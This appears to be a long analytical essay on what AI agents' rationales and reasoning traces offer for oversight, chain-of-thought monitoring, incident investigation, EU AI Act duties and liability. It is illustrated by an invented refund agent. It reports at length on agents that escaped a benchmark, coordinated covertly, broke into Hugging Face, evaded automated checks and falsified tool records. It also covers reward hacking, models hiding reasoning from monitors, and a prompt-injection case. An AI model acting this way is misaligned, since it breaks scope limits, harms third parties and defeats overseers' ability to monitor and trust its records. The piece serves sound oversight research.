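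In 2022 the evidence for the effect on blame was indirect, coming mostly from studies of how people judge reasons and how they blame machines in general. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested the effect and found that a system's explainability made no difference to how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. The worry about companies does not depend on that effect. A customer who reads "our AI agent decided to refuse your claim" has nobody to question, even if they blame the shop. If the shop instead writes "We refused your claim because it arrived on day 31", it at least identifies an actor in Bovens's sense and commits itself to defending the reason.

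## What oversight needs from a rationale

The shop would rather prevent a bad refund than answer for one afterwards, and it can use a clerk, a monitor or a manager to do so. A clerk who approves refunds before the agent pays them needs a justification. A monitor watching the agent at work can rely on signs of a problem alone. A manager reviewing months of decisions may also notice a pattern from such signs, but has to find its cause to correct it.

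### Approving an action beforehand

Suppose a clerk has to approve every refund over £500 that an agent proposes. Like an auditor, she can check the claim against the customer's message, the order records and the policy without knowing what led the agent to propose the refund. If she reads only the rationale, she is relying on the agent's description of the claim instead of checking it.

The clerk sees only the refunds that the agent proposes. If it proposes refunds because customers make threats, and turns away polite customers who report the same defect, every refund she approves may be correct, but she will never see the valid claims it refused.

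Checking everything would also be too slow. In an example from Baum and colleagues, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. To check each one, she would have to make every decision herself, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Baum and colleagues suggest that she write a "normative agenda" in advance, with rules, limits, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. The shop's £500 limit is one such condition. She later inspects the agent's logs and justifications and revises the agenda.

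### Watching an agent at work

A monitor, often another model, flags anything suspicious in an agent's actions or reasoning trace so that software can block it or a person can investigate. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well we can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* presents monitorability as a concrete alternative to faithfulness. A trace can omit half of what produced a bad action and still contain enough for a monitor to detect it.

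The trace doesn't have to have caused the action either. A falling barometer is a good reason to stay in port, although barometers don't cause storms. Suppose 1% of the refund agent's actions are bad, and a monitor flags 80% of the bad ones and 2% of the rest. In 10,000 actions, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
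| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged action is bad is

P(bad | flag) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.008 / 0.0278 ≈ 29%

A clerk who treated every flag as proof would be wrong about seven times in ten. But by investigating the 278 flagged actions, she would find 80 of the 100 bad ones, whereas 278 actions chosen at random would contain about three. At three minutes per action, checking the flagged ones would take her 14 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. The calculation doesn't depend on why flags and bad actions are correlated. The monitor might be detecting a plan in the trace or reacting to the unusual length of traces that follow a threat.

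The calculation depends on how common bad actions are. If only 0.1% of actions were bad, about 4% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, scores monitoring by multiplying the share of bad cases flagged by the share of acceptable cases not flagged. The refund monitor would score 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784 however common bad actions were. This makes the score useful for comparing monitors, but the shop can't use it alone to work out how many false alarms its staff will face.

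The disruption a false alarm causes matters too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the model can easily try again. The shop can hold a refund for an hour with little harm, but an agent that controls machinery may not be able to wait.

There is good evidence that reasoning traces contain useful signs. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But the signs are useful only if something reads them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), its current reasoning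 monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but was not running. OpenAI was judging its own tool in hindsight, but its judgement implies that the reasoning contained warning signs.

### When a sign stops working

A sign that merely accompanies bad behaviour can stop working while the behaviour continues. For example, a monitor might rely on the length of the refund agent's traces. If the model's provider then trains the model to write less to save money, the long traces will disappear, but the agent may give in to threats as often as before.

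Korbak and colleagues describe several ways training could unintentionally have this effect. Developers might reward reasoning for being short or sounding inoffensive. Rewarding only the final answers for looking good might also change the reasoning, because the same network writes both. If developers use a monitor to find and repair faults in their training tasks, over many rounds they may favour models whose faults the monitor misses. In Google's experimental run, pressure on the written thoughts made a model mention fewer of its reward hacks, which suggests that the danger is real.

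The shop might not notice the change. Suppose that after an update the monitor catches 30% of bad actions instead of 80%, and its false alarms stay the same. It will flag 228 actions in 10,000 instead of 278, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement. To detect the drop, the shop would have to run the monitor on cases it already knows to be bad, and repeat this whenever the model changes.

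Even the original 80% is an average, and the 20 bad actions the monitor misses may all be of one kind. Korbak and colleagues add that most of the risk may come from an agent or a person trying to avoid detection, so a test on ordinary mistakes could make a monitor look better than it is.

A sign would be much more dependable if the agent could not carry out the bad action without writing the text that reveals it. Training could then remove the text only by also removing the agent's ability to carry out the action.

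### Do hard tasks require written reasoning?

Korbak and colleagues argue that this is roughly the situation for some tasks. Their argument is about the transformer, the network design that nearly all leading models use.

1. For each token it writes, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, one after another.
2. A result from a late layer can get back to an earlier layer only if the model writes it down as text and reads it again.
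3. If a task has enough steps that depend on one another, the model therefore has to use its written reasoning as working memory.
4. Models learn to write from human text, so by default people can understand this reasoning.
5. Many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that has to escape notice, probably require long planning.
6. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore detect much of this behaviour.

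They distinguish this *necessity* from a *propensity* to reason in writing, which a model may have even on tasks that don't require it. The refund agent's task is so easy that its trace almost certainly reflects propensity.

The first three steps are the strongest, because they follow from how the network is built. Step 4 describes a habit, and a model could in principle start using words in ways that people cannot decode. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning. As people trust agents with more important tasks, one ill-judged command could do serious damage. Even if all five premises are true, the model has to write down only some of its reasoning. A trace could include every calculation needed for a payment and nothing about why the agent made it.

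Findings that UK AISI published in December 2026 bear mainly on step 3. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, explains that recent models can solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier ones without writing out their working. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* shows roughly how fast this is changing. It measures tasks by how long they take people, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. Its researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September 2026 they put it at probably 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly every task in their set.

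Recent models are also better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI, which measured this, gives no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use. In simulated tests with a monitor that saw only actions, recent models went undetected more often, but the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions. Those tests did not involve written reasoning, so they don't directly support Korbak and colleagues, but the result fits their broader idea that complicated misbehaviour is harder to hide.

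The argument therefore still has force for long and difficult tasks, but it covers fewer tasks than it did in 2025 and is too weak to rely on for tasks that a person could finish in half an hour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's findings, that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had anticipated. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

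OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe enough, and says it has relied on written reasoning to provide it. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results and to consider them before training or releasing a model. They thought a small loss of monitorability might be acceptable for a dramatic improvement in alignment. OpenAI called the loss in GPT-6 Astra "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. TNW (2026) reports that researchers who wrote the 2025 paper together are now on opposite sides of a dispute over that model.

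### Reviewing decisions for a pattern

Suppose the manager reviews 1,000 claims, each made within 30 days and for a genuine defect. In 200 of them, the customer made a threat. The agent paid 188 of these (94%) but only 248 of the other 800 (31%). All 436 payments have the entry "Defect reported, within 30 days", and every entry is correct. She will find nothing wrong if she reads only the rationales, but she can find the pattern by comparing the agent's decisions with the customers' messages, provided the action log includes the refusals.

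The comparison doesn't prove that threats made the difference. Customers with expensive goods may be more likely to make threats, and the agent may be favouring expensive goods. In that case, telling it to ignore threats would change nothing. The manager should rerun some of the claims with the threat removed before she rewrites the agent's instructions.

Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" ask for something similar. They require a system to *track* the reasons of the people responsible for it, so that its behavior would change if those reasons did. A well-written rationale can't satisfy this requirement, because it concerns what causes the behavior. Baum and colleagues adopt a distinction between proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, and distal ones, such as a person's plans and values. A self-driving car may respond well to proximal reasons by braking for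 every pedestrian, but still fail to track its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Likewise, the refund agent may respond to each defect and date without tracking the shop's aim of treating customers alike. No single log entry would reveal this, since each covers only one claim.

By the time the manager sees the pattern in a review of this kind, the agent has already refused 564 customers with valid claims. Baum and colleagues therefore want the shop to state its aims before the agent starts work, and to use later reviews to improve those aims.

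### Declared reasons as commitments

Even if the refund agent cannot hold commitments in Brandom's sense, the shop can treat its declared reasons as if they were commitments and check whether it keeps them. The reason "Defect reported, within 30 days" can fail in two ways. The facts may be wrong, which the shop can check at once, or the agent may refuse a refund to another customer who reports the same defect on day 12, even though the same reason applies. The shop can make both checks without knowing whether the declared reason caused the refund.

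An inconsistency does not show which decision was wrong. The reason may have been incomplete, for example if the policy also requires customers to return the goods. But the manager now has a precise question to investigate, which she could not have got from a list of payments alone.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard format for records of this kind, and a rule that an agent may make no lasting change, such as saving a memory or putting a plan into effect, without a record that includes a verdict. The record lists the agent's claim, the evidence for it, any tests, what failed and what is still missing. It also classifies the claim, because different kinds of claim need different evidence. "Customers who threaten us get more refunds" is a claim about association, while "removing the threat would have stopped this refund" is about the effect of an intervention.

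In one example, which Chang and Chang invented to illustrate the format, a system is planning a flood rescue. Its model predicts with high confidence that a route will work, but the system's checks show that the prediction has little support. The system records a hold on the plan and a request for a drone observation. It then adds a revised claim without erasing the first, and approves a different route. Chang and Chang leave tests of a working system to future work.

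Chang and Chang compare the record to an aircraft's flight recorder, which makes it possible to analyse a crash but does not fly the plane. The comparison is a little generous, because a flight recorder takes its readings from instruments, whereas the claims in a TRACE record may come from the model whose conduct is in question. Chang and Chang themselves doubt that language models reason at all. Their scores measure only whether a record complies with a stated policy, so a record could comply fully and still omit the threat.

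In a simpler design, the tool rejects any call that lacks a reason. The agent may also have to choose a label for each call from a short list. A coding agent's labels might be "collecting information", "making a change", "testing a hypothesis" and "undoing a mistake". If it labels a command "collecting information" but the command would delete a file, ordinary software can block the command without understanding the task. The shop could require its agent to choose between "policy refund" and "goodwill payment", then block any policy refund after day 30 and any goodwill payment over £200.

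A logged rationale adds the agent's stated purpose to the action log. A coding agent might run the same tests to look for a suspected fault or to confirm that its work is finished, and the log would show the same command either way. In the refund case, a payment on day 43 could mean that the agent ignored the rule or misread the date. If the declared reason is "request received on day 28", a misreading is more likely, and the shop can start by checking how the agent read the date. The declared reason is not evidence of the date itself, which the software should copy from the order.

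A compulsory field ensures that the agent gives a reason, but not that the reason is honest. The agent can write a plausible reason for a bad refund. But a reason is short and attached to a particular action, so the shop can compare it with what the agent does next more easily than it could a trace.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 12 and 14 of the EU's AI Act cover logs and human oversight of high-risk systems, but neither expressly requires a system to write rationales.

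Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. A summary published with *Article 12* lists those contents as the time of use, the database searched, the data that matched and the people who verified the result.

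A provider might still have good reason to log rationales. A trace showing that an agent plans to skip its tests is clearly relevant to identifying a risk, although Article 12 does not settle whether writing the trace counts as an event. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary event logs are not enough to comply when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. That argument supports recording what the clerk checked before she approved a refund at least as much as it supports storing the agent's reasoning.

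Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. A rationale might help them interpret an output. But they are also meant to remain aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, and a fluent rationale could make that tendency worse. Baum and colleagues argue that setting an agent's rules in advance can count as oversight under Article 14, as long as people can still intervene while the agent works.

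The logging duty in *Article 12* applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI under the product laws in Annex I, according to the dates given with the article's current text. Article 14, in the same section of the Act, follows the same timetable. Ordinary shop refunds probably fall under neither annex, so these articles would leave the shop free to decide which of its agent's rationales to keep.

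## What an incident investigation needs

If the manager discovers that customers have been getting refunds by making threats, she will first want to stop it happening again. Safety investigations have the same aim, and aviation is the usual model for them. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and keeps the investigation separate from any proceedings about blame or liability.

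The separation encourages people to talk, because they have less to fear from admitting a mistake. It also extends the inquiry, because finding that a pilot misread an instrument can be enough to identify a culprit, but preventing the next crash requires asking why the instrument was so easy to misread.

A promise not to blame an AI agent won't make its rationale more candid, because the agent has no licence or career to lose. But the companies that hold its logs do have something to lose, and investigators need their cooperation.

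### Reasons and their causal history

Suppose a pilot lands in fog and runs off the end of the runway. Her reasons for continuing were that she wanted to arrive on time and believed the fog was clearing. But she wanted so badly to be on time because her airline had started ranking pilots by punctuality, and she believed the fog was clearing because her forecast was three hours old. The psychologist Bertram Malle calls background factors like these the causal history of reasons. They explain why a person had the reasons they acted on, and the person may never have thought about them.

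According to *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which applies Malle's categories to AI agents, about three in four explanations of intentional behaviour give reasons. The paper's methods for explaining agents leave out causal history. They may be enough for a user who wants to know what an agent is trying to do, but preventing another incident often depends on knowing the causal history. If the airline only grounds this pilot, the next pilot will have the same ranking and the same old forecasts.

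A rationale is a poor guide to causal history. Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, observes that reasoning produces intentions and typically takes desires as inputs. A reasoning trace could therefore show accurately how an agent got from a desire to a decision without showing why it had that desire. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what the social sciences can teach AI researchers, makes a similar point about a program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders. If a user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, the answer has to explain how it learned this, which a record of how it classified one picture doesn't show.

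Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update from OpenAI that made GPT-4o overly flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. Nobody could have worked this out from the flattering replies alone. Similarly, the refund agent may give in to threats because its training rewarded it for keeping customers happy, and nothing would prompt it to mention this in a log.

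### Which records test which causes

Aviation investigators often use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and influences from the wider organisation. Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea of a chain of causes and sort the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups. The refund examples here are invented.

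| Group | What it covers | Possible cause in the refund case | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | Training rewarded the model for pleasing customers | System documentation, change logs, system prompts, logs from the scaffolding |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information the agent receives | The order database was offline | User prompts, retrieved information, tool records |
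| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out an action | The agent read day 43 as day 28 | Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions |

Reasoning traces and records of the model's actions can also provide evidence about the other two groups. By "cognitive errors", Ezell and colleagues mean observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. They regard these errors as the immediate causes of an incident, which arise from system and contextual factors. An investigation that finds that the agent misread a date should therefore also look for the factors that led to the misreading.

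Ezell and colleagues' case study shows why investigators may need an agent's reasoning trace. In 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose confidential information. The public record did not show whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for its user's, or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first would be a failure of understanding and the second a failure of decision-making, and Microsoft might need a different repair for each. Copilot's reasoning trace could have helped to decide between them, although Ezell and colleagues accept that such traces do not always reflect an agent's actual reasoning.

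All these records have to exist when the investigation starts. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers had agreements under which the provider stored nothing. They recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases. Anyone who wants to rerun the agent also needs the same model version, settings and scaffolding. A manager who notices a pattern after six months may have her own logs but no longer be able to get the provider's records.

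### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag, from a target program. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not give access to the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some discovered they could leave one another messages through a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

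In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents had done and why. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions.

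| Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards |
| What were their instructions? | To use only the specified flaw, with a warning that other methods would fail |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the main board on 8 July, found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and broke in on 11 July |
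| What was their reasoning? | Most wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, and agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope |
| Did they conceal their actions? | They often tried to evade automated checks, but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people |
| Did they collaborate? | Extensively, with assignments, vetoes and shared tools |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

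The agents' actions would make little sense without the messages and the reasoning. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, but much of what the agents did over the next few days was meant to fool the scorer they expected.

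### Why did the agents join in?

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. The analysts tagged every motive they found, so an agent could have several.

| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' trajectories (records of earlier attempts) | 89 |
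| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the most common motives, and the average agent had between three and four motives. This is Davidson's problem on a large scale, because the list does not show which of an agent's reasons it acted on.

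An AI analyst also tried to identify each agent's primary motive. It classified about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand or access the scorer, and about 30% as mainly trying to get solutions or trajectories. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's trajectory to copy a solution, or to see how the scorer had treated it.

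It is also unclear what makes a motive primary. It could be the one an agent wrote about most, the one it regarded as settling whether to join, or the one without which it would not have joined. An analyst who only reads the text can measure the first directly but has to infer the other two. There may be no single motive that an agent needed in order to join, because either of the two main ones might have been enough by itself.

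Reruns could help show why an agent joined the attack. An experimenter could give the agent the scorer's code at the start and see whether it still joined. In a second version, the experimenter would tell the agent that Hugging Face held no solutions or trajectories, and in a third, give it both pieces of information. If the agent stayed out only in the third version, either motive would have been sufficient by itself. The experimenter would also have to decide how to handle the board, because an agent's choice may have depended on what hundreds of others were already doing.

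One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope but still concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None of the seven tags clearly covers following others, which is a different motive from wanting to help them. If many agents joined because others had, the tags would miss one of the main reasons the attack grew.

Even a perfect list of individual motives would not fully explain a group's behaviour. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a rising crime rate, which no criminal intends even though each crime is intentional. Wijk and colleagues needed the agents' messages as well as their reasoning to explain how separate attempts to cheat became a coordinated campaign. In a random sample of 30 agents, one coordinating agent had assigned work to 9, either directly or through others.

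### Asking a narrower question

The survey also argues that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. This helps in investigating the Hugging Face attack, because some of these narrower questions have clear answers even though the question about primary motives does not.

One such question is why the agents attacked in large numbers on 11 July and not two days earlier. They had wanted to know about the scorer since the board began, so that motive alone cannot explain the timing. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed that it could read data from Hugging Face's servers, and the share then rose quickly to more than 90%. News of that success is the obvious explanation for the timing, and the investigators could find it from the messages and actions without determining any agent's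 primary motive.

An investigation also needs to explain why some agents turned to the board while others continued with their tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Because the agents did not choose their tasks, this is better evidence of a cause than most correlations in a log. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board.

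These answers may be more useful for prevention than knowing the primary motive. Telling agents exactly how the scorer worked might have removed one reason for the attack, but it would not have affected their search for solutions. Agents with tasks they could complete would have had much less use for either the solutions or details of the scorer, so removing the impossible tasks would have addressed a cause that the two main motives shared.

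### How far the investigators could trust the records

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), agents had falsified tool records. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but skilful falsification would, by design, be hard to detect. Their first search for deception missed even the obvious tests, which they learned of only on their third visit.

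The agents had interfered with the software that keeps the action log, but they showed little interest in altering their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer would not read it. In one transcript, the tool record is false and the agent's reasoning describes how well the falsification has worked, so the reasoning is evidence against the log. An action log is independent of an agent only if the agent cannot access the software that writes it.

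The investigators could also check the transcripts against the message board. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and probably identified the writer of another six. This is good evidence that few relevant agents were missing from the final dataset, although most transcripts had small gaps.

Earlier datasets were much less complete. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later estimated that this set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. Selecting transcripts this way also overrepresents the agents most involved in the break-in, so the set could mislead anyone trying to describe the typical participant. The final dataset came from a simple search for agents that had used the board.

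No one could have read all this in six days, so the investigators relied on AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that these analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face code repository and given the change a harmless-looking description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying it was, because other agents had approved the change.

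GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them, though they noticed no specific case. The bias towards the agents' viewpoint is the more immediate problem. It probably has little effect on the message counts, but it makes the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people less reliable, because a sympathetic analyst would tend to miss evidence of deception. The motive tags have the same weakness, since they depend on how an analyst interpreted each agent's reasoning.

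Most importantly, the investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it prevented reruns that could have distinguished between possible motives. The investigators had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but experiments on it would have been weak evidence about the deactivated model.

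The terms of access also let OpenAI remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so readers have to rely on paraphrases for the rest. Unlike official air accident investigators, Wijk and colleagues depended on an invitation from the company. They stand by their conclusions, but they say that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

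### What training records could add

The logs showed what most of the agents did, in what order, and what they told one another. The agents' reasoning was also strong evidence that many of them knew the attack was out of scope. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. The reasoning could not show why the model was so ready to behave like this, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

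OpenAI addressed this question in its own technical report, published the same day. It wrote that it had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by testing how the program responded to different inputs. Instead, the agent gained access to the program, copied it and received a reward.

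The review also found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. In one run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they had no legitimate reason to use. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this began when the model generalised from training in which it had a proper tool for working with other agents.

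This is causal history in Malle's sense. An agent on the board might write that it wanted to help its peers, but it would not write that training had rewarded it for collaborating. The explanation is plausible, since rewards are meant to make the behaviour they follow more likely. But many things change during training, and OpenAI measured the trends partly by reading the model's reasoning. Some of the increase could therefore come from the model writing about cheating more openly. OpenAI could test the explanation properly by training a similar model without the faulty rewards and running it on the same benchmark.

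OpenAI ran one experiment that resembles a rerun. It built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks, then gave the model the system prompt and scaffolding used in OpenAI's products. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold, which suggests that instructions and scaffolding make a large difference. But OpenAI changed both at once and does not name the model it tested, so the result does not show which change mattered or whether the research model would have responded the same way.

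### Where the two reports disagree

OpenAI writes that the agents were looking to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues write that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. That would be more worrying for anyone who relies on automated checks, because the agents would be like students trying to learn how the examiner detects cheating rather than just hunting for the answers. Nearly all the tagged agents had both motives, so the same transcripts offer plenty of support for either account. Wijk and colleagues give more detailed evidence for theirs, but it rests on classifications they had little time to check.

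The reports also differ about the falsified records. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different copy, but neither report explains the difference. Future investigators need to know which copy of a log an agent could have changed.

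OpenAI's report also describes causes that no agent's rationale could have revealed. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its tests three days later. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

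In aviation, the levels for supervision and organisation would cover decisions like these. The three groups that Ezell and colleagues propose have no obvious place for them. The agreed scope prevented Wijk and colleagues from assessing OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is reviewing its processes separately. If staff had stopped the run in June and investigated the messages, they might have prevented the July attack even if they had learned nothing about the agents' motives.

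### Duties to report incidents

Several laws require AI companies to report serious incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems and generally gives providers up to 15 days after they learn of an incident, with shorter limits for the most serious cases. Article 73, like the right to an explanation in Article 86, may have little effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report.

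These deadlines get news of an incident to the authorities quickly, but they are too short for a difficult causal analysis. Wijk and colleagues began work on 29 July and did not learn that agents had falsified tool records until their third visit, which started 17 days later. A first report therefore has to allow for later corrections.

Some rules also deal with causes. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asked companies for the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis. At the time, the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to use. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an AI agent, that should mean preserving the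 model and its scaffolding as well as the log, so that someone can rerun the agent.

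## What liability turns on

When someone harmed by an AI agent sues for compensation, a court has to decide who is liable. It may have to determine whether the agent's conduct caused the harm, and whether a particular reason caused the conduct. These two questions are easy to confuse, but many claims don't involve the second, so a log may be decisive evidence even if its rationales are unreliable.

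### Whether the conduct caused the harm

Suppose the shop also sells internet-connected heaters, and its agent can send them commands. A customer complains that his heater keeps switching itself off, and threatens to leave a bad review. The agent restarts the heater and records "heating restored as requested". The heater had been switching itself off because it was overheating, and that night it sets fire to the customer's living room.

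To show that the restart caused the fire, the customer has to show that there would have been no fire without it. He might fail if he was about to press the restart button himself. The agent's reason for sending the command is irrelevant here, because the room would have burned whether the agent was responding to the threat or only trying to get the heating back on.

In a negligence claim, the customer also has to show that the shop owed him a duty of care and did not take reasonable care. California's general rule, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee describes it in its analysis of a bill on AI, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". English courts have judged care by an external standard since *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). In that case, a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch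 fire, and it did. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement, but the court asked what a prudent person would have done. Likewise, the shop could not defend itself by showing that its agent's rationale was sincere.

The customer would look instead at what the shop's staff did, such as letting the agent restart heaters without giving it their temperatures. The log can help him show what the staff could have known. If overheating appears in forty earlier traces, a fire was foreseeable, regardless of why the agent restarted each heater.

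He may also have to show that the shop's carelessness affected what the agent did. If the shop never told the agent to check for overheating, he needs evidence that an agent with that instruction would have left the heater off. Rerunning the agent with the instruction added could provide it. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume this link under certain conditions, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

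Some claims for compensation work the same way. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after they had travelled. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot had given the wrong answer.

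### Defective products

Product liability does not require carelessness. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product, meaning one without the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, and a shop that builds an agent for its own use may count as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive concerns damage suffered by natural persons, so a customer in the EU could claim for damage to his living room. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the price of faulty goods. He therefore could not use it to recover a £1,200 refund that he was refused.

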